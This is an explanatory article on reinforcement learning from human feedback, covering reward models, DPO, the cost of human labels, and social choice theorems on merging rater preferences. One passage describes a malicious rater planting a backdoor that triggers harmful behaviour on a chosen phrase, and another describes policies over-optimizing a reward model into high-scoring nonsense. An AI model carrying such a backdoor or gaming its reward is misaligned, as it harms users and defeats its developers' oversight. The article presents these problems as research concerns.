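# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: limits of scale, diverse human values and data poisoning

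## How preference training works, and the three objections to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will pick. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT in 2022. In July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues) described it as the primary way of preparing large language models for release, with GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples.

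Researchers also adopted the method for alignment, which means making AI systems act on what people want and value. There are three objections to this use: human judgement is expensive to collect and fails on hard tasks, one learned score cannot represent people who disagree, and anyone who supplies preferences can corrupt the model.

### From one prompt to a trained model

Preference training starts from a language model that has learned to predict text and then seen enough example questions and answers to respond to a request instead of just continuing it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with text running to November 2026) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Suppose the starting model produces two responses. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other warmly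 says the stress is normal and suggests one quick run-through, then rest.

A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, reads both responses and picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one comparison, the unit of data for the later steps. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers have commonly reduced the answer to a win or a loss before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Casper and colleagues give an example in which raters always value one option at 1, and value another at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The first option wins most comparisons, although its average value is 1 and the second's is 4.

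Next comes the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for any response. To fit that number to the raters' choices, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the rule becomes

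P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Only the gap matters: adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Say ten raters see the two responses to the panicking speaker, and seven pick the warm one. If the warm response scores 0.85 higher, its predicted chance of being picked is 70%, and the average loss is 0.61. Widening the gap to 2 lowers the loss on the seven labels that favour the warm response, but raises it so much on the other three that the average increases to 0.73. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance matches the actual share of votes.

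In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

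The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of the logarithm of (probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model). It grows quickly when the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely write. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

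Developers need the penalty because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models under reinforcement learning often produce nonsense that scores well. A milder form is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. In a 2022 Anthropic experiment that Lambert reproduces, researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert thinks RLHF can limit over-optimization but never fully remove it.

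The objective has an exact solution, which shows what β does:

best policy(y) ∝ starting model(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the warm and blunt responses are the only options, and the starting model produces them equally often. With the score gap of 0.85 and β = 1, the best policy gives the warm response 70% of the time, the same share as the raters' votes. With β = 0.1, it gives the warm response more than 99.9% of the time, even though 30% of the votes favoured the blunt response and none were mislabelled.

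### Skipping the reward model

The same solution opens a short cut, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023 as direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the formula above for the score gives

r(y) = β log (best policy(y) / starting model(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss in which the policy's own probabilities take the place of the reward model's scores:

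loss = −log sigmoid(β log (policy(chosen) / start(chosen)) − β log (policy(rejected) / start(rejected))).

Developers can minimize this loss directly on a file of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. Lambert notes that in practice even the chosen response often becomes less likely, though the rejected one drops further, and the lost probability may go to responses that no rater saw. In several reports, DPO produces slightly lower quality than full reinforcement learning, but it is much simpler and cheaper to run, and developers have used it widely.

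The choice between the two methods matters little for the three objections, because DPO uses the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry assumption and still fits a reward function, though implicitly.

### Why developers adopted it

Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the method its modern form in 2017, working with simulated agents. People watched pairs of clips of an agent playing Atari games and picked the better one, while a reward predictor learned from their choices and the agent trained on the predicted rewards. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019.

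Preference training was attractive because the alternatives were hard. One was to write the reward by hand, but nobody can put into code what makes a good reply to a panicking speaker, and a crude substitute such as length or the presence of kind words is easy to exploit. Another was to have people demonstrate good behaviour and train the model to imitate them, but demonstrations take effort and their quality is limited by the skill of whoever writes them. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, the textbook's chapter on collecting comparisons, that it is far easier, for people and for AI models, to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The chosen response only has to be better than the other one, so it can still be wrong.

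The case for RLHF rests on the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one. When it is much easier, a rater can guide a model to write better than the rater does. If the rater can no longer tell which of two answers is better, the comparison provides either no useful information or the wrong information.

### The three objections

The first objection, about scale, concerns two separate problems, the cost of comparisons and the competence of the people who make them. The cost recurs because comparisons become outdated. Lambert reports that they work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related model, so a new model needs new labels. A larger budget buys more raters and more time for each comparison, but it doesn't enable a person to judge work that is beyond their ability.

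The second objection is about whose values the score represents. The Bradley–Terry formula uses one r for all raters. A seven-to-three vote for the warm response could mean that every rater mildly prefers it but wavers, or that seven people firmly want warmth and three firmly want bluntness. The fitted score is the same in both cases. It averages out noise if the raters are wavering, but if they are firmly split it favors the majority, and a small β then nearly eliminates the minority's preferred answer from the model's output.

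The third objection concerns security. Preference training treats each label as honest evidence of what people want. A malicious rater could plant a backdoor by preferring harmful responses whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The model's harmful behaviour would then stay hidden until someone used the phrase. If a company collects preferences from its product's users, anyone with an account can be a rater.

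Casper and colleagues, who found relatively little earlier public work that organized the flaws of RLHF, drew up a systematic list of them and sorted them into two classes. A tractable problem is one that better methodology could address within RLHF. A fundamental one is serious enough that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, though improvements may still ease it. The entries that bear most directly on the three objections are these:

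| Problem | Class | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge hard tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
| Cost trades off against quality of feedback | Fundamental | Better and more varied examples take more effort |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | A limit of AI alignment in general |
| Representative, careful raters are hard to find | Tractable | Better selection and training of raters |
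| Individual raters can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality control |

The classification is a set of expert judgements, each justified in a sentence or two, and its makers call the boundary soft. The entry on a diverse society fits the definition of "fundamental" badly. If the difficulty belongs to alignment in general, giving up RLHF does not remove it, because any single system that serves people with conflicting views has to settle the conflict somehow. The difficulty counts against RLHF in particular only if RLHF settles the conflict worse than the alternatives would.

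The entry on poisoning looks too hopeful for a different reason. Its remedy is to select and check raters carefully, which costs money, and in the same list Casper and colleagues class the trade-off between cost and quality as unavoidable. They warn that tight budgets will push companies toward free data from product users, some of it possibly poisoned. They also wrote that nobody yet knew how feasible such attacks were, so calling the problem "tractable" in 2023 was a forecast about defences against an attack that researchers had hardly measured.

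### Where human preferences stand in 2026

In 2023 RLHF made up nearly all of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text prediction, but by 2026 it was one part among several. Lambert describes three kinds of optimization that developers combine, often over many rounds: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

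A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program looks for 77 in the answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs a set of tests. The check needs no human raters. It is also much harder to over-optimize than a learned score, so many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty from this stage. Since the end of 2024, this kind of training has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming, and it takes up a growing share of computing budgets.

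Preference training is still used for questions that have no answer key, such as tone, helpfulness, and when to refuse, but models now do much of the judging. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. Lambert estimates that a label costs less than a cent from a model and a dollar or more from a person. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In it, a model compares responses using written principles. In a newer variant, a model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and a model then grades responses against the list.

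According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest leading models is not publicly known. The fullest descriptions of training come from developers who release their models' weights. Lambert thinks human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more systematically biased. He also thinks companies still regard human data as a major competitive advantage.

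These changes only partly answer the objections. Automatic checks answer much of the first objection where a check exists, but they don't help with contested questions of value. AI feedback makes labels cheaper, but people still choose the principles and write the instructions, and the judging model was itself trained on human data. The questions of whose values count and who could tamper with them therefore still arise, but earlier in the process.

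Different kinds of evidence about preference training support different conclusions. Cost records show what organizations have paid for human judgement, but not whether something cheaper would have worked as well. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, so the dispute is over those assumptions, such as whether raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model supposes and whether an attacker controls a fixed share of the labels. Surveys can measure how much people disagree, and about what, without training any model. Controlled experiments are the best source of evidence about cause and effect. Researchers can train the same model on two sets of labels and compare the results, or give raters questions with known answers and count the mistakes, but the findings may not carry over to larger models and other tasks. Observations of deployed systems avoid that problem because they cover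 real products and users, but a company may change many things between releases, and outsiders rarely see the training data.

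## What human feedback has cost

Several laboratories have published how many comparisons they collected for preference training, and some have also reported how many people they hired. Prices are poorly documented and come mostly from footnotes and outsiders' estimates.

The best-documented figures come from five papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic,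 2022) describes an early chat assistant, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat models.

| Project | Comparisons | Raters | What a rater judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Not given | Two clips of 1–2 seconds |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 | At least 36, thanked by name | Two summaries of a post |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 prompts, each with a ranking | About 40 | Four to nine responses, put in order |
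| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About 162,000 | About 20 people supplied some 80% | Two replies at each turn of a chat |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 1,418,091 | Not given | Two replies, in chats averaging 3.9 turns |

The rows count slightly different things. Ranking four responses produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so InstructGPT's rankings contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The additional pairs took raters little extra work, but they overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Anthropic's conversations typically yielded about four comparisons each, with much of the text in common. People therefore judged far fewer separate situations than some of the totals suggest.

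The teams were small, partly by choice. OpenAI kept to about 40 contractors for InstructGPT because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who do the work full time. A public website can draw far more people, but its operators cannot train and supervise them as OpenAI did its contractors. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a site where visitors talk to two models at once and vote for one, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three votes per person.

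Newer figures are scarce. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model that comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases he names are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

### The price of a comparison

For a small project, Christiano and colleagues did the sum in a footnote. About 5,000 labels took five hours of human work, which at the US minimum wage came to $36, or 0.72 cents per label. For one Atari game:

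5,500 comparisons × $0.0072 ≈ $40.

A day of computing for the same game cost about $25. The labels cost roughly the same, so the researchers saw little left to gain from using fewer of them.

Meta did not publish a price for its Llama 2 data. Lambert, who also writes the newsletter Interconnects, first guessed about $25 million at market rates in Interconnects' *Llama 2*. He soon lowered the figure to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, because he had mixed up prompts and turns, of which there were about four per prompt. Dividing $8 million by the number of comparisons gives a price of $5.64, so for the large project:

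1,418,091 comparisons × $5.64 ≈ $8 million.

Meta collected about 260 times as many comparisons as one Atari game needed, and each cost nearly 800 times as much. Some of the price difference arises because the 2017 figure covers only wages, while the 2023 figure is a guess at what a supplier would charge, including recruitment, management and profit.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, estimates that each comparison costs $0.30 to $0.67, excluding management, quality control and infrastructure. At those prices, Meta's data would have cost between $425,000 and $950,000. In a later issue of Interconnects, Lambert used the Llama 2 numbers and industry rumours to guess that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for a finished model, a figure that may exclude experiments and evaluation. It seems safe to say that a large preference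 dataset cost somewhere from several hundred thousand dollars to tens of millions, but a more exact figure would be a guess.

### What the money pays for

Most of the difference between a cent and several dollars comes from the time raters spend. The raters in the 2017 project watched two very short clips and answered in three to five seconds. In the summarization project, a rater read each summary before seeing the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, then read the post and marked a position on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues report that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison, around thirty times as long as raters spent on a pair of clips.

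Conversations take longer still. At Meta, the raters wrote the prompts themselves, chose between two replies and recorded how much better the chosen one was. In the safety work, they also marked whether each reply was safe. An average example in Meta's data, counting the earlier conversation and one reply, was about 800 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), compared with about 250 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. According to Lambert, buyers must book comparisons in mathematics or programming weeks ahead because suppliers have too few qualified people.

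Estimates of the price per label leave out the time researchers spend supervising raters. For the summarization project, OpenAI ran a paid training stage, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with raters on video calls. Between 10% and 20% of the questions assigned to each rater came from a common pool, so that the researchers could check raters against one another. All this left the project unable to afford an obvious control, which was to have raters spend the same hours writing good summaries and test how well a model did by imitating them. Stiennon and colleagues found that experiment "prohibitively expensive".

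Anthropic economized on supervising its raters. It selected them by spot-checking their writing, not their choices between responses, and let them use their own idea of what was helpful. It also did not expect them to do much fact-checking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Checking links would have added a few seconds to each comparison and raised the price of the dataset.

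Buyers also pay for data they throw away. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, which he counts as a smaller one, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and supplier first agree on long written instructions, then spend the early weeks finding out where raters misread them. The buyer can expect to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

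At $5.64 each, such a contract would buy about 89,000 comparisons. If the six batches were equal and the buyer discarded the first two, about 59,000 would remain, at an effective price of $8.46 each. A team buying for the first time may do worse, because its training system may not be ready to use the data when it arrives. The contract continues anyway, and raters spend the last weeks comparing outputs from a model that the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks it likely that laboratories have spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never reached a final model.

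Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which data companies have failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. These companies also favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new team may wait longer for its data. Their default terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data, which helps explain why so little recent data is public.

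### Why a laboratory has to keep buying

Comparisons become outdated because training moves the policy toward responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model scores such responses less reliably. Developers therefore repeatedly collect new comparisons of the latest model's outputs and retrain the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues found the clearest evidence for this in simulated agents. They collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, when the agent had hardly learned anything, and left the rest of their method unchanged. The reward predictor then captured only part of the true goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over. A program made the comparisons, always preferring the clip with the higher game score, so human error cannot explain the failure.

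For language models, the evidence in these papers is mostly that developers act as if the problem were real. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, 14 in all by Lambert's count, and trained five successive versions of its chat model. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on outputs unlike those it learned from, so Meta gathered new comparisons with its latest model before each round of tuning. About once a week for roughly five weeks, Anthropic replaced the models its raters talked to, and it collected 22,000 of its comparisons this way.

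InstructGPT is a partial exception. Most of its comparisons involved models trained only to imitate written examples, and fewer involved models already trained with reinforcement learning, yet it still improved greatly on GPT-3. Old comparisons also remain useful. OpenAI's summarization team retrained each reward model on all the labels collected so far, and Meta added public datasets built on other companies' models without seeing any harm. Lambert considers fresh comparisons important but acknowledges that the need for them is not well documented. On this evidence, each new model needs some new comparisons, but nobody has published how many.

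### Who can pay, and what goes unlabelled

Spending has grown from $40 to several million dollars, so cost has not been an absolute barrier. For a large company, it was at first a minor expense. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls the cost of alignment modest beside that of the original model. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The paper states that data collection also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but gives no dollar amount.

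Laboratories went on to spend far more, as suppliers' revenue shows. *Alignment-as-a-service* (Interconnects, February 2024) cited a Forbes report that Scale AI, which organizes human labelling, was approaching $1 billion a year in revenue from data services. The figure does not separate spending on preference comparisons from what laboratories pay people to write example answers, prompts and difficult tasks.

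The division of human work between writing answers and judging them has shifted more than once. Meta stopped buying written answers for Llama 2 after 27,540, because the model's own answers were often as good as the raters', and moved the effort to comparisons. Models have since become better than most people at writing ordinary example answers, and Lambert writes that people are still needed at the frontier of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. Much of the human work bought today therefore goes into prompts and hard tasks. Total spending on human data could rise while the share spent on comparisons falls, but the laboratories do not publish the split.

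One company, Arena, sells little besides human preferences. Lambert reports in the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached revenue of about $100 million a year within about eight months of starting to sell model comparisons to companies. Its customers are buying evaluations, though, which may or may not be used as training data.

Cost more clearly affects who uses human raters at all. According to Lambert, many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead, because collecting human data from scratch takes money, contacts and a training system that already works. As a result, the human judgement used in RLHF tends to come from contractors working for a few companies.

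Cost also affects how many contractors judge each comparison. For InstructGPT, only one person judged most comparisons, and OpenAI gives cost as the reason. The summarization team usually did the same so that it could cover more comparisons, even though the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice in 77% of cases, against 72% for a single rater. With money for 30,000 labels, a laboratory can cover 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. Covering more pairs exposes the reward model to more kinds of response. But when only one person has judged a pair, the laboratory cannot tell whether an odd choice came from carelessness, malice or a sincere difference in values. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that several labels per comparison would have helped it find the questions on which its contractors disagreed.

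OpenAI considered it too expensive to have people supervise every task, so it relied on the trained behaviour carrying over to tasks that no rater had seen. Results from InstructGPT were somewhat encouraging, since the model followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data.

### Pay and working conditions

The few published wages for human feedback are low by the standards of the AI industry. *Nano* (2022), a small academic project on steering language models, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk two cents per label, or $79.98 in total. The paper estimates the wage at $9.60 an hour, which requires a label every seven and a half seconds. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project on training models to be both helpful and harmless, hired raters through a contractor. They earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about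 two to two and a half times the local average. They worked eight hours a day on weekdays only, and the project offered regular in-person gatherings to relieve stress.

Some of the work is unpleasant by design. Anthropic collected about 44,000 comparisons by asking raters to provoke its models into harmful responses and then pick the more harmful of two.

How a laboratory pays its raters also affects the data. OpenAI paid its summarization raters by the hour. Anthropic used both Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, a freelancing site where hourly pay is easy to arrange. It found careful work easier to encourage on Upwork, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. Raters paid by the task have a reason to rush, and now to let a chatbot do the judging. They also earn less per hour when tasks take longer. When Anthropic switched to a slower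 method of generating responses, workers pointed out the delay, and Anthropic raised the rate.

These accounts all come from the organizations that bought the labels. Two of them, Anthropic's and *Safe RLHF*, mention efforts to treat workers well, but a project with worse conditions would have had little reason to report those conditions.

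## What theorems say about merging disagreeing preferences

Even if a laboratory could pay thousands of people to judge every pair of responses, it would still have to combine their conflicting judgments into one score for each response. Researchers have studied this step mathematically, usually by assuming unlimited data and asking what can still go wrong. Most of their tools come from social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision.

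### Strength of preference

In the example above from Casper and colleagues, response A is always worth 1, while response B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. Because A wins 60% of the comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. If the starting model writes both responses equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy chooses A about 98% of the time. Its average value is then 1.05, compared with 4 for always choosing B.

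If B's good cases were worth 1.01 instead of 10, every comparison would come out the same, but B would average 0.40 and A would be the better choice. No method that uses only these comparisons can choose correctly in both situations, however many comparisons it has.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They assumed that raters always pick the response they value more and that the learning method has unlimited comparisons of every pair. Even then, for any method that turns such data into one fixed set of scores, there is some population for which the scores rank responses differently from their average value.

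Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the students who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. If 80% of users are well off, about four in five comparisons will favour leaving the grant out, and they don't show how much the other 20% lose.

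The same paper shows that the fitted scores put the responses in the right order if raters' values scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every response. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition. Divisive responses do not, because opinions about them vary much more than opinions about bland ones.

Comparisons can mislead even when nobody disagrees about values. For example, suppose a quick way of solving problems scores 0.6 on 60% of tasks and zero on the rest, while a careful way scores 0.5 every time. The careful way averages 0.5 against 0.36, but it loses 60% of comparisons. Training on comparisons can therefore suppress robust strategies, such as checking one's work and backtracking. Even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons collected during training, the model can end up far from the best achievable result.

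### How a third response changes the winner

Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Raters always pick the response they rank higher, and the three pairs come up equally often.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 |
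| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

A majority of 51% prefers A to B, and 51% prefer A to C, yet B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores only approximate them, and they predict that B would beat A 67% of the time. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes all three equally often, the trained policy writes B about 99.9% of the time.

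If the laboratory retrains without C, A leads B by 0.04 and the policy gives A 60% of the time, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

Casper and colleagues write that when preferences differ under RLHF, the majority wins. That is true with two responses, but with three the majority's favourite can lose, and a larger majority doesn't guarantee that it wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Three people rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins seven pairwise votes and blue wins six, so red comes first although 60% of the group like blue best.

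This happens because, at the best Bradley–Terry fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank responses by average win rate. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out its implications for RLHF. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others.

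The average depends on which opponents a response meets. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, define a response's Borda score as its chance of beating an opponent drawn from the same source as the comparisons. If C makes up a share c of that source, A's score minus B's is

0.01 − 0.5c.

A therefore comes first only if C makes up less than 2% of the sampled responses. Whether A or B comes first can depend on how often the model that supplies the samples writes C, even though C is nobody's favourite.

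Language models add to the difficulty by producing many paraphrases of the same answer, since ten wordings of C count as ten opponents. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so a group of paraphrases shares one portion of weight. The weights depend on which measure of closeness someone chooses.

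However, it isn't obvious that A should win. 51% of raters put A first and B second, while the other 49% put B first and A last. Suppose every rater values a first choice at 1, a second choice at x and a last choice at 0. Then A averages 0.51 and B averages 0.49 + 0.51x, so B has the higher average if x is above about 0.04. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, and its critics object that this rewards blandness.

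Developers can switch voting rules without intending to. Many take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model and discard the minority's votes as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so the Copeland rule ranks A first.

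Using only one rater per pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows the majority in that case. But the majority on each pair is then one rater's answer, which is close to random when people are split 51 to 49.

### Arrow's theorem

No choice of rule avoids every difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

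- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is consistent: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count breaks the fourth condition, which is why removing C could reverse the order of A and B.

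Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF by treating raters as voters and the model's outputs as candidates. Mishra concludes that no voting rule is uniquely democratic and that companies should disclose which rule they use. These conclusions follow fairly naturally. But the theorem shows only that each rule breaks a condition for some set of rankings, not how often this happens with real raters or how much harm it does. The theorem also applies equally to elections, so the problem is not specific to RLHF.

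Mishra's stronger conclusion, that nobody can use RLHF to align a model with everyone, rests on a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen required that at least two people each have the final say over some private matter, and that unanimous preferences prevail. His example had two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the other person read it. The other person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each person decides about their own reading, the other person reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. But both would rather have the prude read it than the other person, so the ranking is circular.

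Mishra's example, in which two raters rank three statements about a political party, doesn't produce such a circle, because one of the statements satisfies every condition. Sen's theorem still holds, but it is about choosing one outcome for everybody. A chatbot can give different people different answers on private matters, and Mishra later recommends models aligned with particular groups.

### A unanimous preference that the score reverses

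Arrow's third condition looks like the easiest to meet, and the Borda count meets it, but an actual reward model may not. The model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features that responses share and cannot set each response's score independently.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest model of this kind, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. Each rater has their own weights and ranks the responses accordingly. Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses fail Pareto optimality, meaning that the fitted model can score response A above response B even when every rater prefers B.

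The proof uses six responses, but four are enough to show the effect. Let P have the features (2, 1), Q (1, 1), R (0, 0) and S (−0.01, 0.005), and let 70% of raters have the weights (1, 4) and 30% have (−1, 0). Both groups value S at 0.01 and R at 0, so everyone prefers S to R. But P and Q differ from the other responses, and from each other, far more than S differs from R, so the comparisons that involve P or Q dominate the fit. The fitted weights are about (0.4, 0.2), so S scores about −0.003, below R's 0. The model therefore ranks the responses P, Q, R, S, even though 70% of raters share the ranking P, Q, S, R.

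This theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the features are fixed, whereas developers often train them along with the weights. However, Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, extends the result to richer kinds of reward model.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids both failures. It fills the collective ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. The unanimity check is necessary because, as they proved, any rule for this linear model that uses only majority outcomes also fails Pareto optimality. Their work is theoretical, and they did not aim to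 outperform existing RLHF methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that produces fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data.

### Groups that want different things

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proved another impossibility result in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). If groups of raters have different reward functions and developers fit one reward to all of them together, a policy trained on that reward cannot match what each group would have chosen for itself.

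The warm and blunt replies to the panicking speaker show why. Suppose one group, with 80% of the raters, picks the warm reply 90% of the time, and the other group picks it 10% of the time. Pooling them gives

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

With β = 1 and a starting model that writes both replies equally often, the policy gives the warm reply 74% of the time. The large group's own policy would give it 90% of the time, and the small group's 10%. The policy is therefore 16 points away from the large group's and 64 points away from the small group's. Each group's gap is the other group's share multiplied by the size of the disagreement, so small groups with unusual preferences fare worst.

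The argument holds only if groups have distinct and stable preferences. If they do, any policy that gives every user the same mix of replies will miss at least one group's target, whether or not it was trained on a single reward. Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting a reward model for each group and training the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This replaces one principle of fairness with another, and the theorem does not show which is right.

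### How much average utility comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a training method achieves, and take the worst case over all populations. Voting theorists call this ratio distortion. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people could end up with, on average, a third of the utility that was possible.

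They assumed that each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses by a personal version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers x to y) = sigmoid(s × (u(x) − u(y))).

The constant s measures how sharply raters tell good from bad. Under this assumption, comparisons carry some information about strength of preference, because people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. Older work on voting assumed that people always choose consistently, and under that assumption the worst case gets worse without limit as the number of options grows.

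Wavering helps only partly, because the sigmoid flattens out. At s = 4.6, a rater picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. Suppose 18.7% of people value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and everything else at 0.1. X then wins half its comparisons with each rival, and comparisons between rivals also split evenly. Completely indifferent raters would produce the same data, yet X has an average value of 0.187 and each rival 0.081. With many responses to choose from, no rule can find X except by luck.

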